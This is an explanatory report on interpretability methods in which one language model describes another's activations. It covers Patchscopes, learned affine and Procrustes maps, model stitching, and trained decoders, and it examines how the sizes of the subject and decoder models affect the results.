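# Reading one language model's activations with another, and how model size affects the result

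## What does it mean for one language model to read another's activations?

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and predicts the text that comes next. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. The model learns how to represent things during training, so engineers don't choose what the activations encode, and a printed activation is a few thousand decimals with no labels. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what these numbers represent. In one of its newer techniques, researchers give a second language model an activation and a question in English, then treat the written answer as a description of what the activation contains.

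Papers call the model under study the target, source or donor model, and "subject model" covers all of these. They call the model that writes the description an explainer, verbalizer or oracle, and "decoder" is the neutral term. Researchers most want to inspect the newest and largest models, so it matters whether the decoder has to match its subject in size, and whether a decoder larger than its subject does better.

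### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks each token up in a table and gets back a vector, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

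$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $a$ comes from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions in the text, and $f$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model makes its prediction by turning the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

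In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

Attention cannot use later tokens, so, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, the activation at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the text "Diana, Princess of Wales", for example, the activation at "Diana" cannot reflect the words that follow. If "Wales" is a single token, its activation starts out as the embedding of a country's name and can come to represent a person only after attention has brought in information from "Princess" and "Diana". The activation at the last token is therefore the one to read to learn how the model represents the whole name.

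However, looking directly at the 4,096 numbers will not show which concepts they represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that nothing in the residual stream's arithmetic singles out its individual coordinates. A concept can lie along any direction in the space, spread across all the numbers.

### What a probe can and cannot answer

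Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts some property. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. To find out whether the "Wales" activation stands for a person or a place, a researcher collects activations for many names, labels each one "person" or "place", fits $W$ and $b$ to the labels, and runs the probe on the "Wales" activation.

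The probe's answer is one of two words. To find the person's nationality next, the researcher needs a new set of labels and a new probe. A probe can reveal that the person married a prince only if somebody made that a category beforehand. Anthropic, the AI company, contrasts such probes with its own trained decoders, which it hopes can act as probes "on demand", so that a researcher only has to write down the question.

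Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, compared the two approaches on twelve tasks with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. Given the activation for a company's name, a probe picked the right chief executive 5.0% of the time. GPT-J, reading its own activation with no training for the purpose, was right 47.8% of the time. The language model did significantly better on six of the twelve tasks. The probe was clearly ahead on one, which asked for the general category an object belongs to (65.6% against 54.8%). However, the scoring favored the language model, because its answer counted if the right word appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of output, at any of the layers where the experimenters tried inserting the activation. The probe had to rank the right answer first, and half the tasks had fewer than 40 data points to train it on. An open vocabulary helps when there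 are many possible answers and few examples of each, but these figures probably overstate how much.

Probes also have the advantage of being simpler than decoders. A powerful enough classifier can infer a property from separate pieces of information in the activation, even if the subject model never combined them. Barez and colleagues describe a standard check for this, in which the researcher retrains the probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A linear probe has little capacity to make such inferences. A decoder has far more, since it has billions of parameters and general knowledge such as world history, and Anthropic warns that its decoders' answers may reflect the decoders' own understanding more than the subject model's.

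### Putting an activation into another model's input

For example, a researcher runs the subject model on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saves the activation at "Wales" from some layer. The researcher then gives the decoder a prompt with a placeholder in it, such as "Whom does X describe?". When the decoder reaches the placeholder, the researcher overwrites the vector there with the saved activation. The decoder then writes its answer from the question and the vector, without being given the name.

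Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran something very close to this with Vicuna 13B, an open chat model of 13 billion parameters, as both subject and decoder. Instead of asking a direct question, they wrote a prompt that listed three names, each followed by a short description, and ended on the placeholder, so that the model would naturally continue by describing whatever the placeholder stood for. With the activation from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom, and with layer 3, a country in Europe. With layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and with layer 5, the title of a Prince of Wales's wife. With layer 6 it gave Diana's name, her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. The descriptions reflect more of the phrase at higher layers, as one would expect if attention were gathering information from the whole name at its last token.

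In this experiment, information from the original text can reach the decoder only through the vector, but the answer may still contain details that the vector didn't. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues note, the layers that run after the insertion can add information. If the layer 6 activation carried only "wife of the Prince of Wales, late twentieth century", a decoder that had learned who she was in training would still write "Diana".

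*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which presents a decoder that can serve several subject models, uses the term self-decoding when the subject and decoder are the same model and cross-decoding when they differ. Vicuna reading Vicuna is self-decoding. The term usually also covers a decoder that is a fine-tuned copy of the subject, although fine-tuning changes the decoder and leaves the subject as it was. Cross-decoding is harder because the two models may use vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the direction that means "princess" in one model may mean nothing in particular in the other. The activation therefore has to be translated, either by a learned map from one model's space to the other's or by an adapter, a small network that turns the activation into vectors the decoder can use in place of word embeddings.

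Methods for reading activations fall into three main families. Untrained patching, as in Patchscopes, inserts the activation into the prompt of an ordinary model and relies on that model's existing abilities. Trained decoders, such as LatentQA and Anthropic's Activation Oracles, first learn from a large set of activations paired with questions and correct answers. In natural language autoencoders, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes them, one model turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation. The text is judged by how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original.

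### Scoring the answers

Suppose two decoders describe the "Wales" activation differently. Deciding which did better takes a measure, and the common ones reward different things.

Precision@1 measures how well a decoder recovers the subject model's next-token prediction. It is the share of cases in which the decoder's most probable token matches the subject model's. It covers only one token, often an uninformative one. For example, the most likely token after "Diana, Princess of Wales" may be a comma, which a decoder can predict without recovering any information about Diana.

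For longer answers, many papers use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and a reference text. The score combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence makes up. If the two fractions are weighted equally, the score is twice the length of the sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. ROUGE-L can therefore score an answer about the wrong person above one about the right person. Suppose the reference is "Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles". The answer "Camilla, the second wife of Prince Charles" shares five words with it in order and scores 0.71. The answer "Princess of Wales until her death in 1997" is about the right woman but shares only the word "of" and scores 0.13.

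*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) is meant to score paraphrases more fairly than exact word matching does. It compares contextual embeddings, which are vectors that a language model assigns to each word based on the sentence around it. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. On the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, it agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures did. But a text can be similar in meaning to its source and still be wrong, as an example from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* shows. The source text reported that Syria had pulled its security forces out of several places in Lebanon, while the decoder's answer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep Palestinians out. The answer gets the general subject right but the actor, action and event wrong,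 and a measure based on shared words or similar meanings can still give it some credit.

A third option is to have another language model grade the answers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* gave two such judges the source text, the question and the answer, and asked for separate marks on topic and detail. On questions of fact, the judges rated 64% to 70% of answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% at least partly right about the details. The average BERTScore for the same task, 0.374, does not show this difference. The sample was only 50 answers per task, and the judges did not always agree. On comprehension questions, one passed 54% of answers for topic and the other passed 40%. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its own judge agreed with humans 81.25% of the time. A larger limitation is that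 a judge only compares the answer with a text, so it gives full marks even when the decoder guessed correctly from general knowledge.

The simulator score instead tests a description by what it predicts. It suits features, which are directions in activation space that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large stock of such directions. For a feature that is strong wherever a text mentions British royalty, the decoder is given the direction and writes a description. A separate model, the simulator, is given only the description and predicts how strong the feature will be at each token of some other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, so the description "British royals" should score well and "countries" badly. The result depends on how good the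 simulator is, and the highest achievable score is unclear. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the existing reference labels for the features scored only 43.3 out of 100, and one trained decoder scored slightly higher, at 45.6. The score also doesn't measure what the subject model uses the feature for.

### Three different questions about size

"Do larger models do this better?" can mean three things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

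A 4-billion-parameter decoder might read an activation from an 8-billion-parameter subject model and answer "a British princess". If a 14-billion-parameter decoder answers "Diana" from the same activation, the improvement comes entirely from the change of decoder. The larger decoder either extracted information that the smaller one missed or made a good guess based on its training data about British princesses.

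If the same small decoder gives a better answer when it reads the "Wales" activation from a larger subject, the larger model might encode more about Diana at that position, or that particular model's activations might happen to be easier to translate. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests the effects of decoder size and subject size separately. Decoders from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters read one Llama model, and a single 4-billion-parameter decoder reads subjects of 4 to 34 billion. Those subjects come from three model families, so they differ in more than size.

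In self-decoding, a model reads its own activations, so a larger model means both a larger subject and a larger decoder. Compared with an 8-billion-parameter model, a 70-billion-parameter model has different activations to read, more skill at reading them, and more facts to fall back on. Neither model needs to translate between activation spaces. *LatentQA* reports that its method scales well with model size. Its decoder starts as a copy of the subject model and is trained to read that model's activations, so the gain could come from the larger subject, the larger decoder or both.

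Even a careful experiment can mix the effect of decoder size with other effects. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Vicuna 7B read its own activations, then had Vicuna 13B read Vicuna 7B's activations. The second setup used a larger decoder, but it also used a learned map between the two models, which self-decoding doesn't require.

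## Can a larger model read a smaller model's hidden states through a learned map?

Vicuna 13B can describe activations (hidden states) from Vicuna 7B, and it generally describes them better than Vicuna 7B does. Other experiments that moved activations from a smaller model into a larger one have worked less well. All of these experiments, including the Vicuna one, depend on a learned map that translates the smaller model's vectors into the larger model's space.

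### Fitting the map

The researchers run both models on the same texts and save an activation from each model at the same token. Each text then gives a pair, made up of the subject model's activation $h_i$ and the decoder's own activation $g_i$. An affine map multiplies $h$ by a matrix $A$ and adds a fixed vector $b$. The researchers choose $A$ and $b$ to minimize the sum of squared errors over all the pairs:

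$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \sum_i \lVert A h_i + b - g_i \rVert^2$$

Fitting the map is ordinary linear regression, repeated for each number in the decoder's activation. The decoder's activation serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. After the fit, the map can translate activations from new texts without the decoder processing those texts.

The vector $b$ is the same for every text, so it carries no information about any particular one. It only shifts the translated vectors toward the region where the decoder's activations usually lie, but the effect of this shift can be mistaken for successful transfer. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes an experiment on small models, each trained on a single language. The experimenters inserted one model's activations for a fact about one country into another model's run on a different country, then measured whether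 the first country's capital became more likely. The affine map changed the probabilities, but the paper attributes this to a uniform shift rather than transfer of the concept, so its main results use a rotation instead.

Overfitting is another danger. If the subject model has 4,096 numbers per activation, each regression has 4,097 unknowns. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted their maps on 10,000 texts, which would be fewer than three examples per unknown. Ridge regression reduces this problem by adding a penalty, $\gamma \lVert A \rVert^2$, for large entries in $A$. If $H$ and $G$ hold the two models' activations as rows, with the averages subtracted, the solution is

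$$A^\top = (H^\top H + \gamma I)^{-1} H^\top G$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the map fit the training pairs less closely, but also makes it less likely to fit their noise.

The ridge penalty can't make up for a lack of variety in the data, though. *StateBridge* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to exchange hidden states instead of text, proves that ridge regression can only output weighted combinations of the target vectors it was fitted on. In that method, the targets are the embeddings of a limited number of sampled tokens, so a ridge map could only output combinations of those embeddings.

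*StateBridge* instead uses Procrustes fitting, which allows only rotations and reflections, so the lengths of vectors and the angles between them stay the same. If the singular value decomposition of $H^\top G$ is $USV^\top$, the best such map is given by $A^\top = UV^\top$. This restriction leaves less room for overfitting, but a strict rotation requires both models to have the same number of dimensions, and models of different sizes usually don't. It also cannot stretch a direction that the larger model uses more heavily than the smaller one. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) found that rotations did as well as unrestricted linear maps on later layers of image networks.

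### What a close match can miss

Suppose a small model has two numbers per activation and a larger model has three, and leave out $b$ for simplicity. The fitting data contain two pairs. Where the small model has $(1,0)$, the larger one has $(1,0,1)$, and where the small model has $(0,1)$, the larger one has $(0,1,1)$. This matrix fits both pairs exactly:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

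A new text produces $(2,1)$ in the small model. Since $(2,1) = 2(1,0) + (0,1)$, the map sends it to $2(1,0,1) + (0,1,1) = (2,1,3)$.

Now suppose the larger model's own activation for this text is $(2,1,4)$. A common way to compare the two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction:

$$\frac{2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 4}{\sqrt{14}\,\sqrt{21}} = \frac{17}{17.15} \approx 0.99$$

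The translation is nearly perfect by this measure. But suppose the first number represents royalty and the second Wales, and the larger model adds 1 to the third number when it has identified which princess the text is about. A later layer can detect this by subtracting the first two numbers from the third. The result is 1 for the larger model's own activation but 0 for the translated one, because the map always makes the third number the sum of the first two.

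A map fitted on more data might recover the missing 1, but only if the small model's activation differs between texts that identify the princess and texts that don't. Otherwise the map gives the same output for both. If nearly every princess in the fitting texts were Diana, regression would tend to include the 1 in that output, and the decoder would receive information that the small model never had.

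A linear map in the other direction, from three dimensions to two, always merges some vectors. For example, a map that reverses both pairs could drop the third number. It would then send both $(2,1,3)$ and $(2,1,4)$ to $(2,1)$, and no later step could recover the difference. A different map might merge vectors whose differences matter less. This limit applies when the small model receives a single vector. An adapter that turns one activation into many soft tokens can preserve more information.

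### Measuring the loss by stitching models together

Researchers can measure these losses in real models by stitching. They run the early layers of one network, translate the output, and feed it into the later layers of another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) traces the technique to Lenc and Vedaldi's 2015 work on image networks.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied model stitching to language models of different sizes. For pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families, they fitted one affine map from the smaller model to the larger and another from the larger to the smaller, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other. They then measured the loss on web text. Loss is the average negative log probability a model gives to the actual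 next token, so lower is better. The arrows show the path an activation takes before the last model in the chain finishes the prediction.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Small → large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
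| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

The round-trip results match the toy example. Small-model activations mapped to the larger space and back still work almost perfectly, because the larger space has room for everything in them. Large-model activations mapped to the smaller space and back work less well, with losses ranging from 1.4% for GPT-2 to 13% for Gemma. Most of what the larger models use to predict the next token seems to fit into the smaller space.

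The small-to-large results are less encouraging. In all three pairs, the larger model predicted no better from the smaller model's activations than the smaller model did by itself. GPT-2 medium did about as well as GPT-2 small, while the stitched Gemma model did much worse than Gemma 2B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model, usually the smaller one, limits the pair's performance. The extra ability in the larger model's later layers did not make up for the loss of its early layers or for errors in the translation.

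They also checked which features survive translation, using features from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as one active on the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to subject matter tended to transfer either well or badly. A decoder that reads through such a map could therefore get the form of a passage right but miss part of its topic. A larger model might still be better at describing an activation than at continuing the text from it, but stitching does not test that.

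### Vicuna 13B reading Vicuna 7B

In their 2024 Patchscopes experiments, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether a larger model can read a smaller model's hidden states through a learned map. They inserted the smaller model's activation into a separate prompt, so the larger model never saw the original text.

In their framework, the activation comes from some model, text, layer and token position. The experimenter then chooses the decoder model, its prompt, the token position and layer to overwrite, and the map to apply to the activation beforehand. In the earlier example of "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B read its own activations, so no map was necessary, and each activation was inserted at the layer it came from. Other choices reproduce older tools such as the tuned lens, which applies an affine map to an activation from a middle layer and inserts the result at the last layer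 of the same model.

To test cross-decoding, Ghandeharioun and colleagues first checked whether the larger model could recover a next-token prediction from the smaller model's activation. The prompt consisted of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, which encourages the larger model to output the token the inserted vector represents. They fitted affine maps between the layers of the two models on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a public collection of text, and evaluated them on another 2,000. Precision@1 reached about 0.7 for the Vicuna pair and 0.8 for the Pythia pair.

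Those are the best scores from many combinations of layers, so most combinations did worse. Inserting the vector into an early layer of the larger model worked best, probably because that left more layers to process it. Scores were also higher when the layer the vector came from and the layer it went into were at matching depths.

The test may be easier to pass than it looks, because the map is trained to match the larger model's activations on the same texts, and those activations already contain some of the larger model's prediction. When two models from the same family would choose the same next token, a map that replaced the smaller model's prediction with the larger model's would score as well as one that preserved it.

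In the second test, the decoder had to describe entities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They saved the activation at the last token of each name from each of the first ten layers of Vicuna 7B. The decoder's prompt had the same form as in the Diana example, with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung before the placeholder. They used ROUGE-L to score the decoder's descriptions against short descriptions from Wikipedia.

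Vicuna 13B generally scored higher on these activations than Vicuna 7B did, for both popular and rare entities, although scores were much lower for rare ones. This is the main evidence that a stronger model can read a weaker model's activations better than the weaker model can. However, the score compares each description with Wikipedia, so some of Vicuna 13B's advantage may come from having more information about the entities stored in its weights.

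The prompt itself interfered with the readings at later layers. When Vicuna models read their own activations, the scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Vicuna 13B, describing its own activations for "Paris Hilton", had identified the socialite by layer 6, but from layer 7 it began describing a placeholder for a variable. The experimenters had inserted the activation at layer 7 or above, after the lower layers had already processed the letter "x" in the prompt, so the model could still draw on the "x" as it generated its description. A low score at these layers therefore does not mean that the activation lacked the information.

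In the Pythia family, by contrast, the 6.9-billion-parameter model described its own activations better than the 12-billion-parameter model did, and using the larger model to read the smaller one was less effective than it had been for Vicuna. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model may be biased toward producing output over working out what its input refers to, but they did not test this. Still, the results from both families fit a simple pattern in which a larger decoder helps only to the extent that it is better at this particular task.

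The paper claims, with good reason, only that cross-decoding works for models from the same family. Pythia models share an architecture, a tokenizer and their training data, and the two Vicuna models are similarly closely related. If the tokenizers differed, "princess" might be one token in one model and two in the other, with no obvious pair of activations to match. Differences in architecture and training could also make the two activation spaces too different for an affine map. The paper leaves open which maps, if any, would work across families.

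### A good fit that failed in Pythia

If a map preserves enough information for a larger model to describe an activation, the larger model might also be able to reason with that activation. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) proposed that models could save computation by passing each other activations instead of text. For models with very different activation spaces, it suggested fitting a linear map once for each pair, using general text.

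In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tested this kind of transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. They gave both models the same prompt, which contained a passage and a question that takes more than one step of reasoning. They used a linear map to translate the smaller model's activations from layer 8 and inserted the result at layer 16 of the larger model, the same relative depth. They then checked whether the correct answer appeared as a whole word or phrase in the larger model's output.

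The results on 396 questions were poor, even though the map fitted well by the usual measures. Its outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own activations, and R², the share of variation in those activations that the map explained, was about 0.88.

| What the larger model received | Outputs containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 8.84% |
| Text written by the smaller model, in place of the passage | 8.33% |
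| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.84% |
| Translated activations, added at a strength of 0.01 | 9.26% |
| A partial blend with the translated activations (weight 0.30) | 4.88% |
| Translated activations as a full replacement | 0.25% |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.76% |
| Translated activations from a different question | 0.59% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.00% |

Adding the translated activations at low strength made no clear difference. The gain over inserting nothing was 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to +1.26. This result provides little evidence about the map, because at such low strength the score would probably stay near the baseline whatever the vectors contained. The larger model had also already read the whole passage, so the activations could help only if the smaller model had worked out something the larger one had missed.

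In the replacement test, the larger model had to continue from translated activations alone, and correct answers fell from 35 out of 396 to an average of about 1. Reinserting the larger model's own activations changed nothing, so the insertion procedure did not cause the drop.

Part of the problem was that the map's outputs were too short. Zhang and Xin had trained it to predict activations rescaled to length 1, so its outputs had an average length of 0.85, while the larger model's normal activations averaged 68.70. Correcting the length raised the number of correct answers only to about 3. Zhang and Xin attribute most of the remaining failure to errors in direction, or to activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

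The experiment has serious limits, many of which Zhang and Xin acknowledge. It covers one pair of models, one kind of task and one depth, and the larger model could hardly do the task to begin with. Zhang and Xin's audit of the scoring casts further doubt on the baseline. They examined 65 outputs that contained the correct answer under a looser rule but did not match it exactly. Only 5 were real answers, all from the condition in which the smaller model wrote text. Another 29 mentioned the right words in passing, and 31 matched only by a coincidence of spelling. The main score excludes the coincidences of spelling but still counts passing mentions, so the 35 successes at baseline may include many cases where the model repeated a name from the passage without answering the question.

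The scores are also too close to zero to show whether the translated activations carried information about the question. Zhang and Xin argue that they did, because activations from the wrong question were just as destructive. But the score with activations from the wrong question was 0.59%, between the 0.25% and 0.76% with activations from the right question, so the results give no reason to think that the question made any difference.

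### Why a close match may not be usable

A cosine of 0.97 can make a match look closer than it is. It corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees, so two vectors of equal length would differ by about 24% of that length. Unrelated activations can also have a high cosine with each other. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports that averaged activations for random pairs of words had a cosine of nearly 1.0, because one very large activation near the start of the text dominated the average. Under such conditions, a map could score well mostly by reproducing what all activations have in common.

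R² partly guards against this because it measures how well a map predicts differences between activations. But it gives larger differences more weight, and a model's later layers may not. In the toy example, the later layers relied on a difference of 1 that barely affected the cosine. Similarly, Csiszárik and colleagues found that when they restricted a map in image networks to a few directions, the directions with the most variation did not always carry the most useful information. The 12% of variation that Zhang and Xin's map failed to predict could therefore include much of the information Pythia-410M needed.

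Errors can also add up across a prompt. Zhang and Xin required the two models' prompts to match token for token, which suggests that they replaced activations along the whole prompt. Each later layer would then combine imperfect vectors from many positions. The first token may be especially sensitive. In pilot runs, Cárdenas Piepereit found that overwriting the unusually large activation at that position ruined all the text the model then generated, and therefore moved the insertion to the end of the prompt. Zhang and Xin did not test whether such errors contributed to their result.

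Replacing a model's activations does not always cause collapse, however. When Chen and colleagues had a larger Pythia model continue from translated activations, its loss rose from 3.14 to 3.99. That is a large drop in quality, but the loss is still far below the 10.8 or so that would come from guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. They fitted their map to activations at their natural length, trained it together with a reverse map, and used smaller models and a different measure, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the different result.

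Translated vectors work better when most of the larger model's own activations stay in place. Chen and colleagues computed a direction in one Gemma model that makes it answer in a given language, translated the direction and added it to the activations of the other Gemma model. For some languages, this switched the language of the answers about as well as a direction computed in the receiving model itself, but for others it hardly worked. They set the strength from the receiving model's own activations, so only the direction depended on the map. A Patchscopes experiment overwrites a single placeholder in an otherwise normal prompt, which is closer to this method than to Zhang and Xin's full replacement. This may be why Vicuna 13B could describe translated activations even though full replacement severely impaired Pythia-410M.

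Even a single insertion can fail. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small neural networks to translate activations between models from different families. For three pairs, each from a smaller model to a larger one, the translated activation was closer to the correct activation than to 19 others in 45% to 50% of cases, against 5% by chance. But when he inserted the translated activations into the larger model, he detected an effect only from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini. For that pair, the generated text matched the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted the activation of a wrong question. The other two pairs, both with Mistral-7B as the receiver, failed in all 30 trials.

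Even the successes were vague. For example, when the original question asked for the square of 9, Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. This is a small single-author preprint in which AI agents ran the experiments and drafted the text, so it is only weak evidence. But it is consistent with Zhang and Xin's result that a map can reach the right region of the larger model's space without carrying over the content.

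### Training the map on the final answer

One obvious remedy is to train the map on what the receiving model does with the mapped activations, instead of fitting it to match activations. Zhang and Xin recommend this for future work, and experiments on image networks support it. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together networks that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. Maps fitted only to match activations did clearly worse than maps trained on the stitched network's output, and at several layers the stitched network's accuracy collapsed. With maps trained on output, ResNet-20, one of the architectures tested, reached nearly its original accuracy.

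However, this kind of training has a drawback for interpretability. Balogh and Jelasity connected layers within a single image classifier and used the stitched network's performance to judge which layers were most alike. Every layer should be most similar to itself. Maps fitted to match activations passed this check every time, but maps trained on the classification task passed it only 64% of the time for one type of network and 24% for another, even though their training had started from the activation-matching solution. Their explanation is that the training finds vectors that are unlike any the receiving layers normally process but still push them toward the right label.

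The same could happen with a decoder that answers in words. A map rewarded only when the decoder answers correctly may learn to produce vectors that prompt likely answers, whether or not the subject model's activation contained them. A map fitted to activations has less opportunity to do this, but it may produce vectors the decoder cannot use. One way to check a map trained on answers is to use Zhang and Xin's control, giving the decoder a translated activation from the wrong text. If the decoder is reading the activation, its answer should change to fit that text.

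## Does a stronger model explain another model better than that model explains itself?

Li and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe the internals of an 8-billion-parameter one, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to describe its own. The larger model tied with the smaller one on one measure and did worse on the rest, in some cases much worse.

The experiment tested the privileged access hypothesis. Li and colleagues take this to mean that if several models get the same training in explaining one model's internals, the model itself will explain them most accurately. Strictly speaking, the decoder is a fine-tuned copy that learns to describe the original model. Barez and colleagues define the hypothesis as an advantage over analysis that looks only at the model's outward behavior. A larger decoder that receives the subject's activations isn't limited to outward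 behavior either, so only Li and colleagues' definition helps with choosing a decoder.

### Making the training labels

To train a decoder, Li and colleagues needed many vectors with known descriptions. They used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from a public collection for Llama-3.1-8B. The collection has about 131,000 features per layer. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public website of machine-written labels for such features.

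The strength of a feature $v$ at token $t$ of a text $x$ is the dot product $a_v(x,t) = h_t(x)\cdot v$. The ideal description $E$ is the one with the highest simulator score:

$$E_v = \arg\max_E\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,t),\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big]$$

Here $\hat a$ is the simulator's prediction. The same score later measures the trained decoders.

The Neuronpedia labels fall well short of this ideal. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that their automated judge had scored as zero. They attributed 43.5% of them to vague or wrong labels and only about 27% to plain mistakes by the decoder. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than". Its label refers to computational terms, while the trained decoder correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

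### Getting the feature into the decoder

The decoder receives a question such as "What does X mean at layer 12?", with the feature's vector in the place where the embedding of X would normally go. Researchers call a vector used in this way a soft token. Training then adjusts the decoder's weights to make the correct description more probable, by minimizing

$$-\log p\,(E_v \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)$$

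over many features $v$ and layers $\ell$. The matrix $\Pi_\ell$ is a projection, which converts the subject's vectors to the length the decoder uses. Llama-3.1-8B and its close relatives don't need one. For Llama-3.1-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers, each layer of the subject gets its own matrix of 8,192 by 4,096, or about 34 million entries, and these train together with the decoder.

Li and colleagues tried two starting points for the 70B model's projections. They either started with random matrices or first fitted each matrix to match the 70B model's own activations on web text, as with the learned maps for Vicuna. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they used only random projections. They say it needed a projection because its activations differ in size from those of Llama-3.1-8B, but an appendix lists the size as 4,096 for both models.

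### The results for Llama-3.1-8B

The test covered 1,550 SAE features that the decoders had not seen in training. It also included two kinds of vector that the decoders had never trained on: full activations from web text, and differences between the activations for two sentences that differ in one fact, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". All scores are out of 100.

| Decoder | SAE features (judge) | SAE features (simulator) | Full activations (simulator) | Differences (simulator) |
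|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, random projection | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
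| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The second-to-last row uses no decoder. The last row is SelfIE, an untrained method much like Patchscopes, with the vector inserted at five strengths and only the best answer counted.

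With a pre-trained projection, the 70B model described SAE features about as well as the 8B model did, with simulator scores of 45.2 and 45.1. The tie may partly reflect a ceiling on this score that hides differences between good decoders. The Neuronpedia labels themselves score 43.3, and every Llama-family decoder with a suitable projection scores within about 2.5 points of that. The judge, a small commercial model called GPT-4.1-mini, rated the 8B model slightly higher. Its 81.25% agreement with human opinion includes partial credit for near misses. When a human annotator compared 100 pairs of descriptions, the judge's preference matched the annotator's exactly 64% of the time.

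The 8B model did better on the other vectors. It scored 49.7 on full activations against 33.8 for the 70B model, and 32.0 on differences against 20.6. On full activations, the 70B model also did worse than the 8B model had done without any training, and worse than copying the nearest label. What the 70B model learned from SAE features transferred poorly to the vectors that a researcher inspecting a real text would start from.

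### Why this doesn't settle the question of size

The 70B model is the only decoder in the experiment that is much larger than its subject. Besides being larger than the 8B model, it had to read through a projection, and Li and colleagues trained it only with LoRA. The 8B model did as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, but it had no projection to learn. In the 70B runs, they also used LoRA to train the projection, and a LoRA update can change a matrix only along a limited number of directions, so a random projection had to stay largely random.

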